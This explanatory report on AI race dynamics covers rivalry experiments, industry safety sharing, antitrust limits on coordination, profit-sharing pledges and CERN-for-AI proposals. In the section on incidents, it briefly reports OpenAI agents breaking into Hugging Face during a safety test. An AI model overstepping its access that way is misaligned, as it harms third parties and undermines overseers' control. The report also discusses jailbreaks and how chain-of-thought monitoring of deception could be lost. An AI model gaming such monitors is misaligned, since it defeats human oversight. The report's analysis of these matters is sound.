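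When the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In their fullest model, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move is 0.607 in log odds, which means the odds of playing unsafe are multiplied by e^0.607, or about 1.83. If someone had a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a safe move by their rival, the chance would rise to about 65% after an unsafe one. This estimate applies to someone whose own last move was safe and whose position in the race was average.

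The regression planned in advance gives a smaller estimate, with a coefficient of 0.28 (an odds ratio of about 1.33), and narrowly misses statistical significance. It allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the larger effect may come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the association as causal.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the model accounted for people's first moves, and not significant (p = 0.11) when it didn't. Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead more likely to play unsafe again.

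All 172 pairs read the same description of the race and only the maximum risk changed, so the experiment provides no evidence that describing the race differently would have made people act more safely. To test that, researchers could tell half the pairs that they were jointly responsible for developing a technology safely, while keeping every payoff the same. The experiment also left out the shared danger that advocates of reframing emphasise, because one player's setback did not harm the other.

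It does suggest that people react to what their rivals have done. This agrees with the experiments on names, in which expectations about the other player seemed to account for most of the effect. But a rival's conduct is much harder to change than a name.

### Role-playing the AI race

Simulation games give participants more to consider than a choice between two options. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players represent governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that are trying to develop radically transformative AI.

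Companies usually ended up racing each other. Players representing companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own decisions. Companies generally sided with their home governments, and a bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so the prize for being first was smaller than it would be in a winner-takes-all race.

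Good outcomes almost always required competitors to cooperate, but companies rarely did so without government intervention, such as nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Players seem to have found it easy to talk about safety, but even after they had agreed to slow down and concentrate on it, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

These findings come from what the three lead facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an independent expert, and people tend to remember dramatic sessions better than dull ones. The designers also built the game around race-like conditions, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so racing was to be expected. No comparison group played the same game without the race story. The sessions are more useful for showing how an agreement might break down than for estimating how often it would.

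### Would boards and governments behave like the participants?

Laboratory experiments have much smaller stakes than boardroom decisions, but that may not be the most important difference between them. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* analysed a game show whose contestants chose to split or steal a large prize. About 50% cooperated, close to the 53% in an earlier laboratory study of a similar game. Economists who studied 117 televised games also found that the size of the prize made no significant difference. So people don't necessarily become more selfish when more money is at stake, although nobody in these shows was risking a company or answering to shareholders.

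A bigger problem is that most participants knew nothing about their partners. In a single anonymous game, the game's name may be the only clue to what the other person will do. Frontier developers know their rivals' products, public promises and past behaviour, and their staff move between companies, so a new slogan should change their expectations much less. It might still matter when they have little other information, for example when each is deciding what to do with a model that its rivals don't know about.

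In the laboratory, the game's name also came from an experimenter with nothing to gain from either player's cooperation, whereas descriptions of AI competition often come from the competitors. If a leading company calls for everyone to see AI as a shared project, its rivals may reasonably suspect that it wants to keep its lead. A government or an independent scientific body would probably be more believable, though not to everyone.

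Companies also differ from individuals in how they choose the people who make decisions. The Zürich results suggest that a friendly name mostly affects people who already care about others. A chief executive like that might respond to talk of shared risk, but investors can withhold money from a cautious company, and its board can replace the chief executive. No participant in these experiments could be removed for cooperating. Investors may also favor caution because a disaster could destroy the value of their shares, but then the size of the expected loss matters more than how the competition is described.

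Governments are even less like the people in these studies. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave their opinions straight after reading a short article, while a minister hears competing arguments from officials, companies and allies for months. The respondents could favour both military investment and cooperation with China, but a government negotiating limits on AI may have to give up one to get the other. Public opinion can still affect what a government is willing to propose, so a message that persuades voters could matter even if it persuades no ministers. But the effect would have to survive opposing messages, which the study did not test because each respondent read at most one article.

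## Has shared safety research changed how rival companies compete?

If developers react to their rivals' conduct as the laboratory players did, shared safety research might influence them more than a new description of the competition, because it gives them some evidence of that conduct. The leading developers have shared more of this research since 2023, but they gave up little by sharing most of it. The information that would most reassure a rival is also what a company most wants to keep secret.

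### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a non-profit for joint work on safety. Amazon and Meta joined later. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee. The list does not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, roughly a thousandth of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

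In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes these as vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help develop biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary, and the companies' lawyers helped define its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

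The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. That is plausible, since a company that hears about a jailbreak can block it before anyone tries it on its model. But the companies fund the Forum, and outsiders have little to check its account against. A commenter on an online forum points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement isn't public.

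The members have also used the Forum to protect their businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through it to detect Chinese competitors that extract results from their models to gain an edge, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). These rivals are cooperating to stop others from catching up, which is poor evidence that they have stopped seeing AI as a race.

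### Tests of each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests. The exercise took some of their researchers' time, and both companies faced the embarrassment of having a competitor publish their models' faults.

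Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them but made more mistakes. OpenAI said GPT-5, which it released that August, did better on several of the problems the tests had covered. But the tests took place only weeks before its release, so they probably had little to do with the improvement.

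The companies competed as hard as before. Shortly before they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude but kept access open for safety tests. It said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the joint research and that he expected competition to stay fierce while safety teams worked together.

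### The joint paper on written reasoning

About 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of cheating or deception. The researchers warned that developers could lose this safeguard, for example by training models to write reasoning that looks good, or by switching to designs that reason without words. They asked developers to measure how informative the reasoning is and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release a model.

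The companies' researchers shared an argument in the joint paper, but signing it didn't commit their employers to anything. In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of tests for monitoring written reasoning, the kind of work the paper recommended. However, OpenAI had warned against penalising models for what they write in their reasoning four months before the paper, so it may have been continuing its own research. Following the recommendation puts a company at a disadvantage only when a design with less readable reasoning is also more capable. If a company gave up such a design because its rivals had agreed to do the same, that would be good evidence that joint research had changed how it competes.

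### A standards body run by the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three were already discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination in an essay on September 12, so the essay cannot have started the talks.

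Government pressure and a recent accident are more likely causes. Li Jia (2026), of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarises a report that the White House considered a public-private regulator, but that the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The accident happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

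The companies plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Li reports that the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors and decide how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face evaluation at first. Some people in the industry worry that the new body could shut competitors out of setting the standards.

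A duty to report accidents would go well beyond anything the companies did in 2025, because they would have to disclose failures they would rather hide. But in September the organisers were still choosing the body's leaders and had not decided whether it would run tests itself.

### Information that would give away a lead

A company loses very little by sharing a jailbreak, since the flaw has no commercial value and competitors' models may have it too. It also loses little by sharing test results for released models, because competitors can test those models themselves. It gives up much more if it tells rivals what an unreleased model can do, how it trained the model or when the next one will be ready.

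This more valuable information matters most for restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain pacing only if each sees the other's progress soon enough to respond, and a list of jailbreaks doesn't reveal that progress.

The known exchanges have included almost no information of this kind. The 2025 tests covered only released models. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies may have feared that working together on unreleased models would attract regulators' attention, but ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well. The Forum's category of dangerous capabilities could include unreleased models, but its progress update gives only flaws and protective measures as examples.

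Companies could instead show their secrets to a third party. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping its promises without telling competitors how its models work.

### The Race to the Top

Anthropic also has a theory of how one company can change its rivals' behaviour without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract researchers those companies also want to hire. The companies still compete, but partly over safety. A company that copies a practice to avoid losing staff is responding to an incentive, so this is not quite reframing.

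Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

This would be much stronger evidence if he named the practices and the companies. Published safety frameworks may be an example, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced theirs after Anthropic, but governments were asking for such policies at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then misjudge what recruits care about. They might adopt the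 practice anyway, at least until they noticed that it made no difference to hiring.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that by racing to superintelligence to lead by example, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race too. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says the strategy works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to insist on leading. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does so, but not always.

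Sharing safety research can also speed up the field. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, were trying to make AI do what people want. They jointly published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of the method to build ChatGPT, whose success greatly intensified commercial competition.

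Whether the Race to the Top has done more good than harm depends on how fast Anthropic's rivals would have moved without it, which nobody can observe. Its benefits alone would be easier to establish. Anthropic could publish a list of practices it adopted first, with the dates competitors followed and what they gave up to adopt each practice.

### What competition law lets rivals share

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, regardless of the justification.

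ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) lists three considerations that affect the antitrust risk of exchanging information: whether the information is strategic or routine, whether it is current or historical, and whether it concerns one company or combines anonymous data from several. Sharing a summary of last year's jailbreaks across the industry would carry little risk. Sharing the abilities and release date of a company's next model would carry a high risk on all three counts. Competition law therefore discourages the disclosures that would help rivals pace themselves against each other.

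Felstead notes that one statute requires courts to judge qualifying research partnerships by the rule of reason, and another exempts exchanges about cybersecurity threats. But in December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance, and in May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections for sharing information. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

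### Would an agreement to slow down be lawful?

A company may slow down on its own, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. An agreement between rivals to slow down together is much riskier. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could treat it as a limit on output and therefore illegal per se. Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed to protect the public.

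Companies could reduce the risk by each signing a separate contract with a shared auditor, which would test models and trigger pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible would also help prove an agreement between the companies. A law requiring every developer to stop at a specified level of danger would largely solve the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

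Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement among AI developers to hold back a technology they considered dangerous would differ from this case, because the carmakers held back one that would have protected the public.

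EU law also allows a defence that American courts exclude when they find an agreement illegal per se. The companies would have to prove that the agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A slowdown by all the leading developers might not leave enough competition, and it is unclear whether avoiding a catastrophe would count as technical or economic progress. A joint pause would be legally risky in the EU too, though less clearly unlawful than in the United States.

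### The dispute over an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Both could be right, because agreeing on how to test models is much less risky than agreeing on how fast to build them.

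Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their evidence includes public statements of support that the other companies' leaders made the day the essay appeared. Companies in an assurance game need to show rivals that they are being cautious, and the lawsuit may make executives more reluctant to do so, even if it fails.

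Officials were also wary. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief had said he was open to "creative solutions" but would pursue unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile in September. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse". These critics thought the leading companies were trying to gain at everyone else's expense, whereas Amodei had described a shared interest in safety.

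Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption, which had become part of the annual defense bill by mid-September, according to Claims Journal. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The exemption might make companies more willing to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in unreleased models, but it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

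## Have promises to share the gains weakened the incentive to win?

Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete for the same gains. Some developers have gone further and promised to give away part of those gains. If people can rely on such a promise, it changes what the winner and the loser receive, not just how the competition is presented.

### How sharing narrows the gap

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth V, and the winner must give a share s of it to the loser. The winner keeps (1 − s)V and the loser receives sV, so winning is worth (1 − 2s)V more than losing. With a prize of $100 billion and a share of 10%, the winner keeps $90 billion and the loser gets $10 billion, so winning is worth $80 billion more than losing.

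Most actual promises would send the money to charity or the public. The winner would keep (1 − s)V and the loser would get nothing, so the gap between winning and losing would be (1 − s)V.

| Share given away | Gap if the rival receives it | Gap if the public receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $98 billion | $99 billion |
| 10% | $80 billion | $90 billion |
| 40% | $20 billion | $60 billion |

The recipient matters even more in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where two teams that don't know their own capabilities have a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If the winner gives the loser 1% of the gains, the chance falls only to about 49%. It falls to 44% at a share of 10%, and to zero at a share of a third or more, because a team with a stake in its rival's success has less reason to take risks. But if the share goes to the public instead, the chance stays at 50% however large the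 share is, because a team that cares only about its own income still gets nothing when its rival wins.

Money is also only part of the prize. A company can share its profits by contract, but not the power and prestige that come from being first. Suppose a developer values those at half of the $100 billion. Giving the rival 40% of the other half then leaves a gap of $60 billion instead of $20 billion.

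### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised more than money. If a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it, because it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When it began taking investors' money, OpenAI (2019) added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors received nothing.

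If rivals believed this, a careful company in the lead could take its time over the last stages, since OpenAI would be helping it instead of trying to overtake it. The promise also makes the lead more valuable, though only to a careful company, because the first to get close would gain OpenAI's help. The main weakness is that OpenAI would first have to conclude that a competitor was safer than most and about to win, and it has commercial reasons to doubt either.

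There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, so the promise formally stands. But Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, the new statement he published in April. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, which it could do without giving up its own project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman promised in *Our principles* to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he did not mention the clause.

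Altman's later remarks suggest the same thing. In October 2026 he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. One was to merge the leading labs' work, which resembles what OpenAI offered in 2019. But he also said that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) gives a fuller version in which he said that OpenAI could not give up its advantage while waiting for everyone to coordinate. A company in an assurance game might well reason this way, but in 2018 OpenAI had offered to step aside without asking its rivals for anything similar.

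### The cap on investors' returns

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion.

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects what is known about the terms. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, apparently for new investors. In 2023, journalists reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. A separate limit applied to AGI itself, which Fortune (2024) described as outside the investors' deals, so they might earn nothing from it.

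On paper, these terms weakened one important incentive, because investors who had reached the cap gained nothing more if a huge success became even bigger. Below the cap, they still had strong reason to want OpenAI to win. Returns above the cap went to OpenAI's own nonprofit, so rivals had no more reason than before to accept losing.

In 2025 OpenAI gave its investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the earlier caps and received a stake in the company. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports OpenAI's estimate that this stake was worth about $130 billion when the company was valued at over $500 billion, so the stake was roughly a quarter of the company.

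The difference is largest if OpenAI succeeds spectacularly. Suppose a first-round investor's $10 million turns into $5 billion. Under the cap, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $4 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps all $5 billion, and the foundation benefits only from its own stake and a right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the foundation probably does better under the new terms, because it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. It probably does worse if OpenAI succeeds spectacularly, which is the outcome people race for.

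OpenAI may have dropped the cap just as it was about to matter. The company was valued at $300 billion in March 2025. Ignoring later share issues, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $3 billion would by then have held a stake worth about 100 times what they paid.

While the cap was in place, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and raised enormous sums to build larger models. It might have moved even faster without the cap, but there is little sign in its releases or spending that the cap made it more patient.

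### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed a promise, open to any developer, to donate part of any future profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rate depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with an income tax, each successive slice of profits has a higher rate.

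| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total, about $488 billion, is just under 10% of its profits. That money would go to the public, and the company would keep the remaining 90% or so.

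O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause should always leave signatories a reason to earn more, partly so that they don't try to evade it, and should keep them competitive with companies that haven't signed. Both requirements make it easier for a company to sign, but they also preserve an incentive to win, which limits how much the clause can slow a race.

The promise is cheap for a company that is unlikely to win. If it has a 1% chance of reaching these profits and would then owe the same amount every year, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value. That is around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that American courts would probably allow such a promise, because courts judge a company's decision by its expected cost at the time. On the same assumptions, the expected cost for a company with a 50% chance is more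 than $32 billion. A developer therefore becomes less likely to sign as its chance of winning the race appears to grow.

No leading developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's cap on investor returns had a similar purpose, but it applied to particular investors and was not tied to the size of the world economy.

### Offers of shares in 2026

Developers have recently offered shares in themselves, which are worth something before anyone wins. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers affected by AI. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports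 that this commitment and other pledges, including matched donations by employees, would put about 20% of Anthropic's shares towards the public good.

This is a larger sacrifice than a promise about profits in 2060, although Anthropic will own the fund outright. But it's unlikely to make Anthropic less eager to win, because the fund's share can grow as the company does. That gives employees who care about the public benefit another reason to want Anthropic to outgrow its rivals.

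According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to a national wealth fund that would pay returns to citizens, and had discussed the idea with White House officials for over a year. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June would take a one-off 50% of the stock of the most important AI companies for a public fund, the Chinese financial site CFi (2026) reports. No committee had considered the bill by early July, and OpenAI's proposal would probably need approval from Congress too.

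A national fund could make rivalry between countries worse. If the US government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit when OpenAI took business from Chinese companies. It would also have a financial interest in a company it was supposed to regulate, a conflict that Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

### Sharing between countries

O'Keefe and colleagues saw cross-border payments as one of the Windfall Clause's main advantages over taxes, which governments mostly spend at home. They thought such payments could make international competition for AI's benefits less hostile. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise lists keeping the gap between leading and lagging nations from widening as one aim of sharing profits.

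Recent proposals focus more on access to the technology. Under the merger plan Altman described to his staff, the leading labs would work through one international consortium, which would supply its models to participating countries. A country that joined would have less need to build its own frontier model and wouldn't have to wait for a winner to share its gains.

Promises of access or money would appeal most to countries that have no realistic chance of leading. They would be less persuasive to a government that races because it fears domination. If China's leaders thought American superintelligence could disable their army, a share of the profits would not reassure them much, and they would also have to trust the winner to keep paying.

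### Does it matter that the payment comes after victory?

Promises to share the winnings can change the contest itself, although critics can object that they don't. Two prospectors who sign a contract to split whatever either finds have no reason to race each other to the river, even though neither gets paid until someone finds gold. The contract works because each prospector gets half of the other's gold and a court would enforce the agreement.

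AI developers have promised much smaller shares, have offered their rivals none of the money, and might not pay. If each developer promises its rival a share s of a prize worth V, and the winner pays with probability q, the expected gap between winning and losing is (1 − 2qs)V. A promise of 40% narrows the gap to 20% of the prize if payment is certain, but only to 60% if the chance of payment is one half. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies might use contractual loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying. OpenAI's restructuring shows that a company can also change the terms before the largest payments fall due.

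Supporters can reply that these promises build trust and legitimacy even if they don't change the payoffs much. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing the Windfall Clause would send a meaningful signal and strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. Anthropic may also have wanted legitimacy, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a time of growing hostility to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). But a company that wins public acceptance may face less pressure to slow down. A competitor also can't tell from a pledge of shares whether the company tests its models properly, which it would need to know before being cautious itself.

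OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of the most elaborate promises to share the gains, and they are also fierce rivals. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without their rivalry. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says the incentives created by commercial and national competition are hard to escape. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), it defends commercial competition as a source of progress and a safeguard against concentrated power.

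A payment would affect the race more directly if companies earned it by holding back. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund helped developing countries pay for giving up ozone-depleting chemicals as they phased them out. An AI equivalent would compensate a developer for revenue lost by delaying a model, making caution less costly no matter who eventually won.

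## Has any proposal for a CERN for AI moved a leading developer?

If developers built their most capable models together, they would not be racing each other. Advocates of such a project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, though others use the name for much smaller schemes. Some of the smaller schemes now have funding, but there is no public record of a frontier developer joining, merging into or slowing down for a CERN for AI.

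### Why CERN was possible

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when many of the continent's best physicists were leaving for the United States. Schukraft (2004), in *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration*, describes its main aim as pooling resources for basic research that no single country could afford. Above all, members shared the cost of particle accelerators, the huge machines physicists use to study what matter is made of. Each member state has one vote on the governing council. Chatham House, a London think tank, sees this as protection against control by any one country.

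Particle physics was also easy to share because it had little commercial or military value. Other nuclear research had much more, so the founders left some of it out of CERN's work. In an informal history of the founding, Seifert says he thinks the United States backed a laboratory without test reactors because it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and still produce science that Americans could use. He admits he inferred much of this.

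Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell their models, armies want those models, and the largest companies can pay for their own infrastructure. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. But CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* says that developing a frontier model costs 3.5 times as much each year. At that rate, the successor to a $1 billion model from 2027 would cost about $43 billion in 2030, and even the richest companies might want to share the cost.

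The argument from cost appeals most to those who are behind, and most European governments already can't afford to compete alone. This helps to explain why they took up the idea and American companies did not.

### Four kinds of project

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a shared computing centre for any large research project from a "CERN for Frontier AI" that would train the most capable models itself. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a public research centre that is independent of industry. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes a project limited to safety research. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposed joint development of frontier models in his essay *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. The Future of Life Institute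 (2024) described the most drastic version, which would move all frontier training into one facility.

| Purpose | Example | Members | Effect on existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research centre | Hoos and Irgens | EU states and like-minded countries | More competition for researchers |
| Safety research only | *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | Leading experts, with or without governments in charge | They grant access to their models by agreement |
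| Joint frontier models | Brundage | A few companies and countries at first, eventually all countries | They contribute a growing share of their computing power and staff |
| Monopoly on frontier training | Future of Life Institute | An international group of countries | They stop training frontier models in their own facilities |

A research centre like the one Hoos and Irgens want would impose no requirements on OpenAI or Google, so it is unlikely to change what they do.

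Safety research is the part of AI most like CERN's work. Much of it has little commercial value, so governments could collaborate on it and leave out more sensitive work, as CERN's founders left out reactors. But unlike CERN's physicists, who could build their own accelerator, safety researchers need models that belong to developers. Chatham House warns that developers will want to keep their data and designs private, and that a public laboratory would learn about problems late. It also notes that the best safety research may happen alongside the people who build the models.

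*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises the possibility that leading labs would cut their own safety research if a joint project did it for them. It suggests giving some of the labs' researchers positions at both their lab and the joint project.

A monopoly could end the race among companies, but only if nobody trained a frontier model elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's version therefore includes an inspectorate backed by restrictions on chip imports. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. Companies would have to stop training frontier models, which their business depends on, so governments would probably have to compel them.

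### What Brundage's plan leaves out

Brundage thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. In his version, members would start by protecting chips and data centres from theft and sabotage. They would then work on safety together and agree on rules for building more capable models. They would pool resources to develop AI far beyond human ability only after these steps, and would then share access to it around the world.

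The order matters because pooling everyone's best methods in an insecure data centre would make them easier to steal. If the project gained a large lead, it could take its time on safety without much fear that a careless rival would overtake it.

He also suggests a way to begin without any company taking a large risk. One company could contribute 1% of its computing power, a second could match it, and the first could then raise its share to 3%. Alternatively, companies could sign an assurance contract, which takes effect only when enough others have signed.

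A contract of this kind could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, each developer got 3 if both were cautious and 1 if both raced. If the contract binds them only when both sign, a developer that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs and 1 if its rival doesn't. A developer that refuses gets 1 either way, so signing cannot leave a developer worse off.

This works only if someone can enforce the contract, and it gets harder with more companies. If four signatures out of five are enough, each company has a reason to hold out and be the one that races while the others can't. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation but lets any one company block the project.

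Brundage suggests that companies might join a CERN for AI to avoid harsh regulation or nationalisation, to sell more equipment, to gain prestige, or because they think it is right. Equipment sales would appeal more to chipmakers and energy companies than to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the leading developers already have prestige. Fear of regulation is probably the strongest reason, but it depends on governments looking ready to act.

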